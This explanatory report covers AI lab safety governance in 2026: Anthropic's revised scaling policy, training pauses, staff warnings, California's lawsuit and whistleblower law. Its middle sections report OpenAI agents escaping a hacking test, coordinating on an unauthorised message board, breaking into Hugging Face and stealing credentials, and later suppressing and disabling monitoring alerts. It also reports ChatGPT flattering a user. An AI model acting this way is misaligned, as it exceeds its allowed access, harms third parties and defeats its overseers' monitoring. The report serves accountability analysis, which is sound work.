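### Anthropic's changed commitment to pause

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, and to pause if it could not build them in time.

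Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the commitment always had an exception. In 2023, the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy extended it to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the commitment was unconditional. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

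The new version drops the general commitment to pause. It separates the steps Anthropic will take regardless of its rivals from those it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic will keep its existing protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons, while security strong enough to stop governments from stealing its models is now an industry-wide recommendation.

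The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July still contains promises that depend on competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in sensitive fields.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
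| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | To delay until its own protection is at least as good |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

These promises do not require a delay when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless. That may be the most likely situation, since Amodei says leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but this leaves the decision to its leaders.

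Anthropic says it gave up the commitment mainly because one developer can't control the total risk. It argues that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor cites an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". The policy acknowledges, however, that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic was responding to a disadvantage it expected to face later.

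Anthropic (2026) also says that its thresholds were hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But those tests didn't prove that the models could help someone build a weapon, and laboratory studies took so long that newer models were available before the studies ended. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it clear evidence to persuade rivals and governments to act, but the evidence was ambiguous and the US government had become more interested in competing.

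Some of the old policy's future requirements might also have been impossible for one company to meet alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

### Arguments for and against conditional promises

The competitive problem resembles a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) points out. Suppose developers A and B can each wait for better safeguards or go ahead without them. The table gives invented payoffs, with A's first.

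| | B waits | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A goes ahead | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by going ahead whatever B does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if B waits, and 1 instead of 0 if B goes ahead. The same is true for B. Both therefore go ahead and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited.

If A unconditionally promises to wait, B can get 4 by going ahead. But if A credibly promises to do whatever B does, B can get only 3 by waiting or 1 by going ahead, so it should wait. A good reason to make a promise conditional is that it gives a rival something to gain from being careful.

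If a company may lower its safety standards when a rival's are weaker, it must be able to check what the rival is doing. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly judge their rivals' safeguards themselves, and each could benefit commercially from finding them inadequate. If two companies with such clauses underestimate each other's safeguards, both may lower their standards. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival, but this offers little protection if the rival has almost no safeguards. Its other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, is stricter, but OpenAI also judges whether that condition is met.

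The payoffs may be wrong too. The payoff for going ahead alone might be 2 instead of 4 if doing so could cause a disaster that also ruins the company. Waiting would then be the best response to a rival that waits, and companies would mainly need to reassure each other that they will wait. Some employees appear to see the situation this way. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed a petition for a coordinated slowdown, compared rapidly self-improving AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

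Williams and Freund also worry that Anthropic's change removes a useful warning to governments. If a leading company stopped work because it thought its next model was too dangerous, governments would probably pay attention. They are less likely to react to a report in which the company admits the risk is too high but explains why it is continuing. Other developers may also use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

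Mowshowitz, the blogger behind thezvi, writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word and conclude that if Anthropic can't keep such a commitment, nobody else can be expected to.

Williams and Freund were initially concerned about the new policy but came to view it more favourably. They think a company should be honest about its constraints rather than leave in place a promise it won't keep. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, which could force a costly pause. If it wanted to use the exception, it would also have had a reason to play down how much risk its own model added. Anthropic now publishes a report on its overall risk every three to six months, and a list of safety goals with its progress towards them. It still writes the reports and grades its progress itself,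 and must seek outside review only in some cases.

Honesty is an advantage, but the old commitment to pause may have been useful even if Anthropic would never have paused. Anthropic says it developed stronger filters to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons because the policy required them before it could release more capable models. A non-binding goal puts less pressure on engineers when a launch date is close.

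### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed some work in the summer of 2026, after their agents broke into real systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests. It also paused riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, for several weeks. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning.

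Both companies made real sacrifices without waiting for their competitors to agree. But the pauses were short and partial, and Anthropic had resumed most of the work by 1 September. They are weak evidence of what either company would do if a fix took a year. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step. Adler wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", with companies using the extra time to build serious preventive controls.

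Later that month, Amodei (2026) called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and warned that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed about the incentives but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A leading company could benefit from an industry-wide slowdown that preserved its lead. Anthropic's delay to its next training run in November is harder to explain this way, because it applied only to Anthropic.

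Lotz reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research more capable ones. Amodei calls a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable" and wants a federal law to make other developers slow down too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports stronger regulation but doubts that Anthropic can lead by example while it keeps building more powerful models, because rivals may copy its speed as well as its safeguards.

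## What happens when staff warn of a danger in advance?

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The monitoring was meant to show how advanced the models were and keep them secure. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees say the company added no security measures in response.

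Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman of the New York Times saw the e-mails and described them in an article on 29 September, which The Straits Times and India's Business Standard also carried. The e-mails are better evidence of a warning than later recollections, because the employees wrote them before anything had gone wrong. But published accounts date them only to some months before the attack, so it is unclear how long the executives had to act.

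Employees also told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the everyday security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. 杨 (2026) reports these details and OpenAI's reply in a Chinese summary of the article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson, said that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but acknowledged that it needed to improve its safety work faster. In the reply as 杨 reports it, Pusateri does not deny that the exchange took place.

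### Reports from outside researchers

Independent security researchers told the New York Times that OpenAI had at first disregarded their warnings too. They had found flaws that let them read employees' internal messages, and others that would have exposed the company's source code and users' ChatGPT conversations. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI.

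Pusateri said OpenAI acts on such reports as soon as it receives them. The dates of each report, reply and repair would show who is right. Companies that pay for reports of flaws receive many worthless ones, so a slow answer may reflect poor triage more than indifference. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security firm Abundant Security, said OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a laboratory that had grown extremely fast and cared more about beating its rivals than protecting its own systems.

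In early November, OpenAI raised its top reward for reporting a flaw to nearly $172,000, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). It also invited researchers from the security firm Cathedral to test its defences alongside its own staff. The larger reward may attract more reports, but staff still have to read them promptly.

### The attack and the signs before it

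In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. During the test, agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. The evaluator METR found that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face says the intruders accessed five customer datasets.

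In their e-mails, the employees had warned of a general weakness. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists specific signs of trouble that the company's staff and software later detected.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about it |
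| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that a shared software service had an intruder with administrator access | Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they knew about |

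OpenAI reacted quickly on 5 July, without outside pressure, but it repaired a broken service without understanding what the agents were using it for. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day through a different flaw.

Better monitoring might have prevented the attack. OpenAI already had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run it on these tests. When OpenAI later tried its monitors on records of the incident, it concluded that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This strongly supports the two employees' complaint. However, OpenAI had by then used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitoring, so the result may overstate how well the software would have worked at the time.

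### What OpenAI did, and when

Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it on its own systems. It announced the break-in on 16 July without naming a culprit. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's staff to discover that agents in the company's research systems were gaining administrator access to a group of computers. The following day, staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found an OpenAI address in its own investigation. The two companies identified the attacker by comparing this evidence.

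| Date | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| 19–20 July | Stops the hacking test, then blocks anyone from running it; temporarily cuts off all outgoing network access from its research test environments |
| 21 July | Tells the public that its models were responsible |
| 23 July | Reports internally that it has shut down all work with the family of research models involved and locked away their weights; finds one more version running on 29 July |
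| 25 July | Stops all training and use of the research model mainly responsible, and of models derived from it |
| 18 August | Announces a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, stricter isolation and wider monitoring; keeps its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold |
| 26 August | Publishes its technical report, on the same day as an independent one by METR and the safety group Redwood Research |

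In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) accepted that the new controls would slow its research. The August rules require stronger isolation for any code a model writes. OpenAI designed the network so that breaking through one barrier should not be enough to reach the internet or another internal system. The company also requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

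OpenAI gave differing explanations for these measures. On 18 August, it told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It also cited the hacking ability of its unreleased Astra model. Eight days later, OpenAI wrote that it was strengthening its safeguards "in response to this incident" and, separately, because of Astra. Both dangers probably played a part, but the July shutdowns came before the Astra assessment and were plainly a reaction to the attack.

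Political pressure is a less likely cause of the first measures. TechSpot wondered whether Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced the slowdown. In a letter around 10 August, Sanders threatened Senate action if OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did nothing, but OpenAI had already shut down the models involved. If its two-week pause was over by 18 August, the pause must also have begun before the letter, by 4 August.

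The intervals below start from the internal team's sighting in late May because the dates of the employees' e-mails are not public. Hugging Face's announcement is the trigger.

| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Time before pressure | 26 May to 16 July | About 51 days |
| Time to first measure | 16 July to the first stopped tests on 19 July | 3 days |
| Time to lasting fix | From 16 July | Not yet established |
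| Time to disclosure | 26 May to 21 July | About 56 days |

The three days are weak evidence of how OpenAI responds to pressure. The announcement did not mention OpenAI, and the company stopped the tests because of its own alert. The first and last intervals would be longer, perhaps by months, if counted from the e-mails.

The lasting fix may not work, because it relies heavily on monitoring. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI would need to show that its new controls still work when agents try to switch them off.

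### California's lawsuit

State officials began demanding evidence within weeks of the attack. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). California announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September, a day after the New York Times described the e-mails. On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the corporation it controls.

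The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It says OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it kept such tests under strict control. The complaint blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

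The test was meant to measure how well models find and exploit software flaws, so its designers had good reason to expect that a model might find one in the test environment itself. OpenAI stresses that its agents exploited previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, which is a fair point about the particular route they took. The court may have to decide whether OpenAI needed to foresee that exact route or only the general danger.

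California also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to the complaint cited in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total is hard to interpret without details of each case, because the incidents could range in severity from an agent opening a forbidden web page to one taking over another company's server.

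The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its inquiry. It says the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and instead supplied public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is true, investigators have seen little of what employees told one another before the attack.

Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The spokesperson pointed to the company's technical reports and new safeguards, and said it would keep working constructively with the Attorney General's office. OpenAI does not appear to have filed a formal answer in court yet.

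Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar incidents. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, thinks OpenAI's weak security and careless training are partly to blame, but that other AI companies are not much better. Even if he is right, other companies' failings would not excuse a company that misled the public about its own precautions, which is part of what California must prove.

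California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. If the court found that both defendants had committed 1,000 violations each, the penalties would total $5 million. An order restricting how OpenAI tests models could cost a company of its size much more.

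### Normalisation of deviance

California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of trouble. People ignore a sign when they see it and decide to carry on, and miss it when it never reaches them or they don't recognise it. Research on earlier disasters offers explanations for both.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any such damage. Vaughan's 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, describes a pattern that repeated itself:

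1. Engineers found damage that the design did not allow for.
2. They investigated and concluded that the risk was acceptable.
3. The shuttle flew again and returned safely.
4. The safe return made similar damage seem normal, so the next case caused less alarm.

Vaughan found that the managers had redefined what counted as safe over several years. They mostly followed NASA's rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

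OpenAI's decision on 27 June resembles the second step. Responders investigated strange behaviour, traced it to a test and let the test continue. They may have been so used to agents misbehaving that agents leaving notes for one another might have looked like another odd shortcut. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a route its developers did not intend, as a common problem in training and testing. Most of the cheating it sees involves looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of code.

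But the theory applies only when people see repeated warnings and grow used to them. At OpenAI, different people seem to have seen different signs. One team saw the message board in May, and on-call staff came across it on 27 June. The leaders handling the incident on 5 July did not know it existed, so they could not have grown used to it.

Another of Vaughan's ideas, "structural secrecy", fits this part of the record better. In a large organisation, specialised teams and reporting procedures can keep information from the people who need it, even if nobody is hiding anything. OpenAI's own account of poor communication between teams is similar, and it is relatively comfortable for the company because it implies that no individual made a bad choice.

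The executives' reply to the two employees is harder to explain with structural secrecy, because the warning reached people with authority. The reply fits Vaughan's account of schedule pressure at NASA, where meeting the launch timetable had become so routine that people seldom saw it as a trade-off against safety.

The Challenger case also shows why the burden of proof matters. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. Some later testified that they felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. Similarly, OpenAI's test continued on 27 June because responders saw no need to stop it. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule reverses this burden for the most severe alerts, since staff must pause unless they can show that the alert is false. The rule would have helped in June only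 if someone had rated that alert as severe.

### Organisational silence

The management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken used the term "organisational silence" in 2000 for a widespread habit of withholding concerns. They argued that it often starts with managers who dislike bad news, or who assume that employees are self-interested and that management knows best. Such managers keep decisions to themselves and respond badly to criticism. Employees compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is pointless or risky. Managers then hear fewer complaints and may take this to mean that all is well.

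In a later study with Patricia Hewlin, Milliken and Morrison interviewed 40 employees in several industries. About 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with their boss. The study was small and relied on people's memories, so it shows that many employees have had this experience but not how common it is in any one company.

The two OpenAI employees spoke up, so the theory cannot explain why their warning failed. It might explain why others kept quiet afterwards, since some colleagues may have decided not to raise the next problem if they heard that executives had put the release date first. These colleagues could have included the team that saw the message board in late May.

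There is no public evidence that this happened. The team may not have heard about the e-mails, or may have told its own manager, who took the matter no further. It may also have thought the behaviour was interesting but harmless. Employees later spoke to the New York Times anonymously because they were not authorised to discuss sensitive matters. Their anonymity could reflect fear of their managers or an ordinary confidentiality rule.

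OpenAI is introducing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. These rules should help employees who don't know whom to tell. They would help less if employees expect their concerns to be dismissed, unless executives also have to answer them in writing and explain why they chose to go ahead.

### How hindsight changes a warning

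After a disaster, it is easy to find the warning that came true and forget those that came to nothing. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events, including a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely various outcomes had been. People told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than those who weren't told the outcome, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

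An example with invented numbers shows how this could distort the case against OpenAI. Suppose staff raise 200 security concerns a year, and ignoring them leads to one serious incident. A journalist who works backwards from the incident finds one ignored warning, while the executives remember 199 others that came to nothing. If each concern took a day to investigate, investigating them all would have delayed work by 200 days to prevent one incident.

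Much of the damage from an escaped agent falls on others, as Hugging Face discovered, so a company that counts only its own losses will ignore too many warnings. If it is also racing its competitors, acting on them may not seem worthwhile. A good triage system would not treat all 200 concerns alike, because they differ in quality.

The public does not know how many similar warnings OpenAI's executives received in early 2026, or how many proved unfounded. Testing the executives' judgment fairly would mean collecting every security concern from those months, removing any mention of what happened later, and asking independent experts which ones deserved action. If the two e-mails did not stand out, the case against the executives would be weaker.

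The hindsight objection is weaker than it looks in the case of the e-mails. The employees did not need to predict an attack on Hugging Face, because better monitoring would have helped against many kinds of misbehaviour. The executives reportedly replied with a release date, and in the published accounts they do not argue that the existing monitoring was adequate. That was a poor answer given what they knew at the time.

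The decision of 27 June is easier to defend. The on-call staff knew that agents were communicating in an unexpected way, but had no particular reason to expect them to attack another company two weeks later. But the staff had also found that the agents were using the shared service to move through the network, a recognised sign of an intrusion. OpenAI seems unsure how harshly to judge its staff. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered" an earlier response, while its blog post from the same day says they "should have". The responders' notes from 27 June, if California obtains them, would show what the staff knew and why they let the test continue.

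## What can former employees change?

People who leave an AI company can criticise it without risking their jobs, and they may know of problems that outsiders can't see. In 2024, former OpenAI staff helped force the company to change how it treats departing employees, and the change took only days. Their warnings about its products have had much less visible effect.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

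OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Kelsey Piper's (2024) Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* revealed that anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned through their work. This equity was often most of their pay. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take it back was "egregious and unusual".

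Piper's second report, on 22 May 2024, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents and explained how the company applied the pressure:

1. The founding documents of the company that handled OpenAI's equity gave departing employees 60 days to sign a general release, or their vested equity would vanish.
2. The release included the ban on criticism (a non-disparagement clause). In return, employees got only the equity they already owned.
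3. In two cases, the papers expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer.
4. When one former employee still refused, OpenAI said that people who did not sign could not take part in future share sales. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so this could have made the equity almost worthless to its owner.

Outsiders didn't know about the agreements because even admitting that one existed was a breach. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that more than 500 people may have signed. The estimate is rough because it comes from an incomplete list of former staff, not a count of signatures. Some people on the list had gone on to test or regulate AI for governments. If they said nothing critical about OpenAI, the public could easily have concluded that they had no criticisms.

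### Kokotajlo's refusal and the company's reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. On 11 May, he confirmed on LessWrong that he had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement for departing staff. He estimated that the equity he was giving up was at least 85% of his family's net worth. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, cites press estimates that value the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million.

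Piper published the first report on 17 May, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within about three hours. The next day, Sam Altman apologised and said the company had never taken anyone's vested equity and never would. By 22 May, OpenAI was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also promised to release former employees from existing ones, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

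Altman said he had not known about the threat to equity. But Vox found his signature on the founding documents that contained it, dated 10 April 2023, about 13 months before Piper's first report. The signature does not prove that he knew, because executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team did catch this" about a month earlier. By the company's own account, it knew about the problem for roughly a month before the report, and it reversed its policy five days after the report.

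The publicity almost certainly caused the quick reversal. OpenAI might have rewritten the clause eventually, since staff had already noticed it, but a company representative was still holding a departing employee to the seven-day deadline that spring. The change was also easy to make, because it did not require OpenAI to delay a model or lose a customer. If the company had never taken anyone's equity, it gave up only the threat of doing so.

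Former employees still had to keep OpenAI's confidential information secret. A former employee at the evaluator METR commented on LessWrong that this duty restricted safety criticism more than the ban on disparagement did, because it covered anything a person had observed inside the company. The commenter also mentioned informal pressure, such as a company becoming less willing to collaborate on research. Another was unsure whether people could say that OpenAI had released them, because their release did not lift the ban on mentioning the agreement. That person wrote to ask the company for permission, and it agreed.

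The dispute also affected Anthropic, whose standard severance agreements had included similar terms. In July 2024, a co-founder said the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

### The right to warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

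The letter asked advanced AI companies to commit to four principles:

- to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity or other earned benefits
- to give current and former staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let staff discuss risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets
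- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

The last principle is the most demanding because it would let an employee decide that the internal process had failed and then disclose company information. The signatories accepted that people should first use an adequate anonymous channel if one exists.

OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that staff could already use an anonymous hotline. According to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024), it also stressed the need to keep its technology confidential so that rival countries could not benefit from leaks. The hotline had opened in April and the board had formed its safety committee in late May, so neither was a response to the letter. In October 2024, OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy,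 saying it had "long had" one. No company is known to have adopted all four principles.

The letter and the dispute over equity had a clearer effect on politicians. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. Five senators wrote to Altman about the agreements the same month. In September, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the letter, told a Senate subcommittee that AI companies put deployment ahead of rigorous testing. *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* (Miller, 2024) describes the hearing. The SEC has not announced any action on the complaint.

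### Adler's writing on ChatGPT and mental health

Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, left at the end of 2024. In October 2025, he published an analysis of a three-week conversation in which ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian, that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. Adler ran a sample of ChatGPT's messages through classifiers that OpenAI and MIT had designed and publicly released to study users' emotional well-being. More than 85% of the sampled messages showed unwavering agreement with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was special.

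The percentages come from one extreme conversation, so they don't show how ChatGPT treats most people. But they suggest OpenAI already had tools that could have flagged that conversation. Anyone with the transcript could check Adler's findings, which did not depend on confidential information.

In a New York Times essay on 28 October, Adler challenged Altman's claim that OpenAI had mitigated serious mental health problems and could therefore allow erotic conversations. Adler wanted OpenAI to publish its data on these problems regularly so that the public could see whether they were becoming less common. OpenAI had published its estimates of psychosis, mania and suicidal planning among users the day before. The essay can't have caused that release, although OpenAI might have known the essay was coming. A single set of figures also could not show whether the problems had eased, which was Adler's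 main point.

In August, after the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI had already promised better protection in long conversations. The lawsuit is therefore a more likely cause of its later work on long conversations than Adler's analysis, though Adler may have given engineers useful ideas.

### The brief against OpenAI's restructuring

Former staff may have had more influence on OpenAI's corporate structure. In April 2025, twelve of them, including Adler and Kokotajlo, submitted a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They argued that OpenAI would betray its mission if the nonprofit lost control of the business, and that the company had cited this control to recruit and reassure employees.

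On 5 May, 24 days after the filing, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. It credited discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose later agreements strengthened the board's safety committee. The attorneys general probably mattered more than the former employees because, unlike them, they could have blocked the restructuring. Former staff had also signed a public letter urging the attorneys general to intervene. Records of what the officials read and asked for in April would show whether the former employees' warnings added anything to the officials' own concerns.

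These former employees may have helped to preserve a body that can halt a release. If so, they had an important but indirect effect on safety.

### Robinson's resignation from OpenAI

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he announced his resignation after three and a half years at the company and called its culture "broken".

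Robinson criticises OpenAI's whole method of releasing a product, looking for problems and improving the safeguards, which the company calls iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's essay as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as models become more capable. Robinson's example was the attack on Hugging Face. The proposed remedy, quoted in Chen's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (2026), was "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before a release.

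A company can make a product steadily safer by learning from its mistakes if each one is small, but nuclear operators can't rely on this method because a single mistake can be catastrophic. OpenAI could reply that its Critical threshold already requires extra caution before release, and that it cannot discover every problem in a laboratory. In response to the essay, OpenAI said it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

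OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, five days before the essay appeared, so the essay did not cause that decision. Robinson might have influenced it by arguing for caution inside the company, but would have done so as an employee. In November, OpenAI let outside assessors work inside the company, and California sued OpenAI. Neither event has a known link to Robinson.

Other departures have had even less visible effect. When Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, left in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its advertising plans, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, warning that "the world is in peril". Sharma's warning was too general to give Anthropic a particular problem to fix, and Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI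 and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he did not give a specific reason for leaving.

### What whistleblower law covers

California, the European Union and the US Congress have each taken up the gap in whistleblower protection that the right to warn letter described. Their rules differ in whom they protect and whether a company must have broken the law for protection to apply.

| Law | Former staff | Lawful but dangerous conduct | Protected reports |
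|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Not mentioned | Covered if the danger is specific, substantial and catastrophic | To the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues who can deal with the problem |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Covered | Mostly not covered, unless the conduct defeats the purpose of the rules | To the employer or public authorities, and to the public in limited cases |
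| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025 | Covered | Covered if a company fails to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | To the employer, federal authorities or Congress |

SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who discovers a danger might not qualify. The law bars contracts that would stop protected employees from reporting dangers, and large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

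SB 53 defines catastrophic risk about as narrowly as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident), which leaves out many product harms. For example, CNN (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, after she opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", and said the dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Whoever is right, an objection to sexual content would probably fall outside SB 53.

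The European directive gives former employees more protection, because it covers information they gained in a job that has since ended. They can report through a confidential channel that the EU's AI Office opened in November 2025. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks from their most capable models, so neglecting a serious danger may be a breach. The directive also protects some people who go public, for instance when authorities fail to act on a report or the danger is imminent. It is less clear how much the directive would help someone in San Francisco whose former employer retaliates there.

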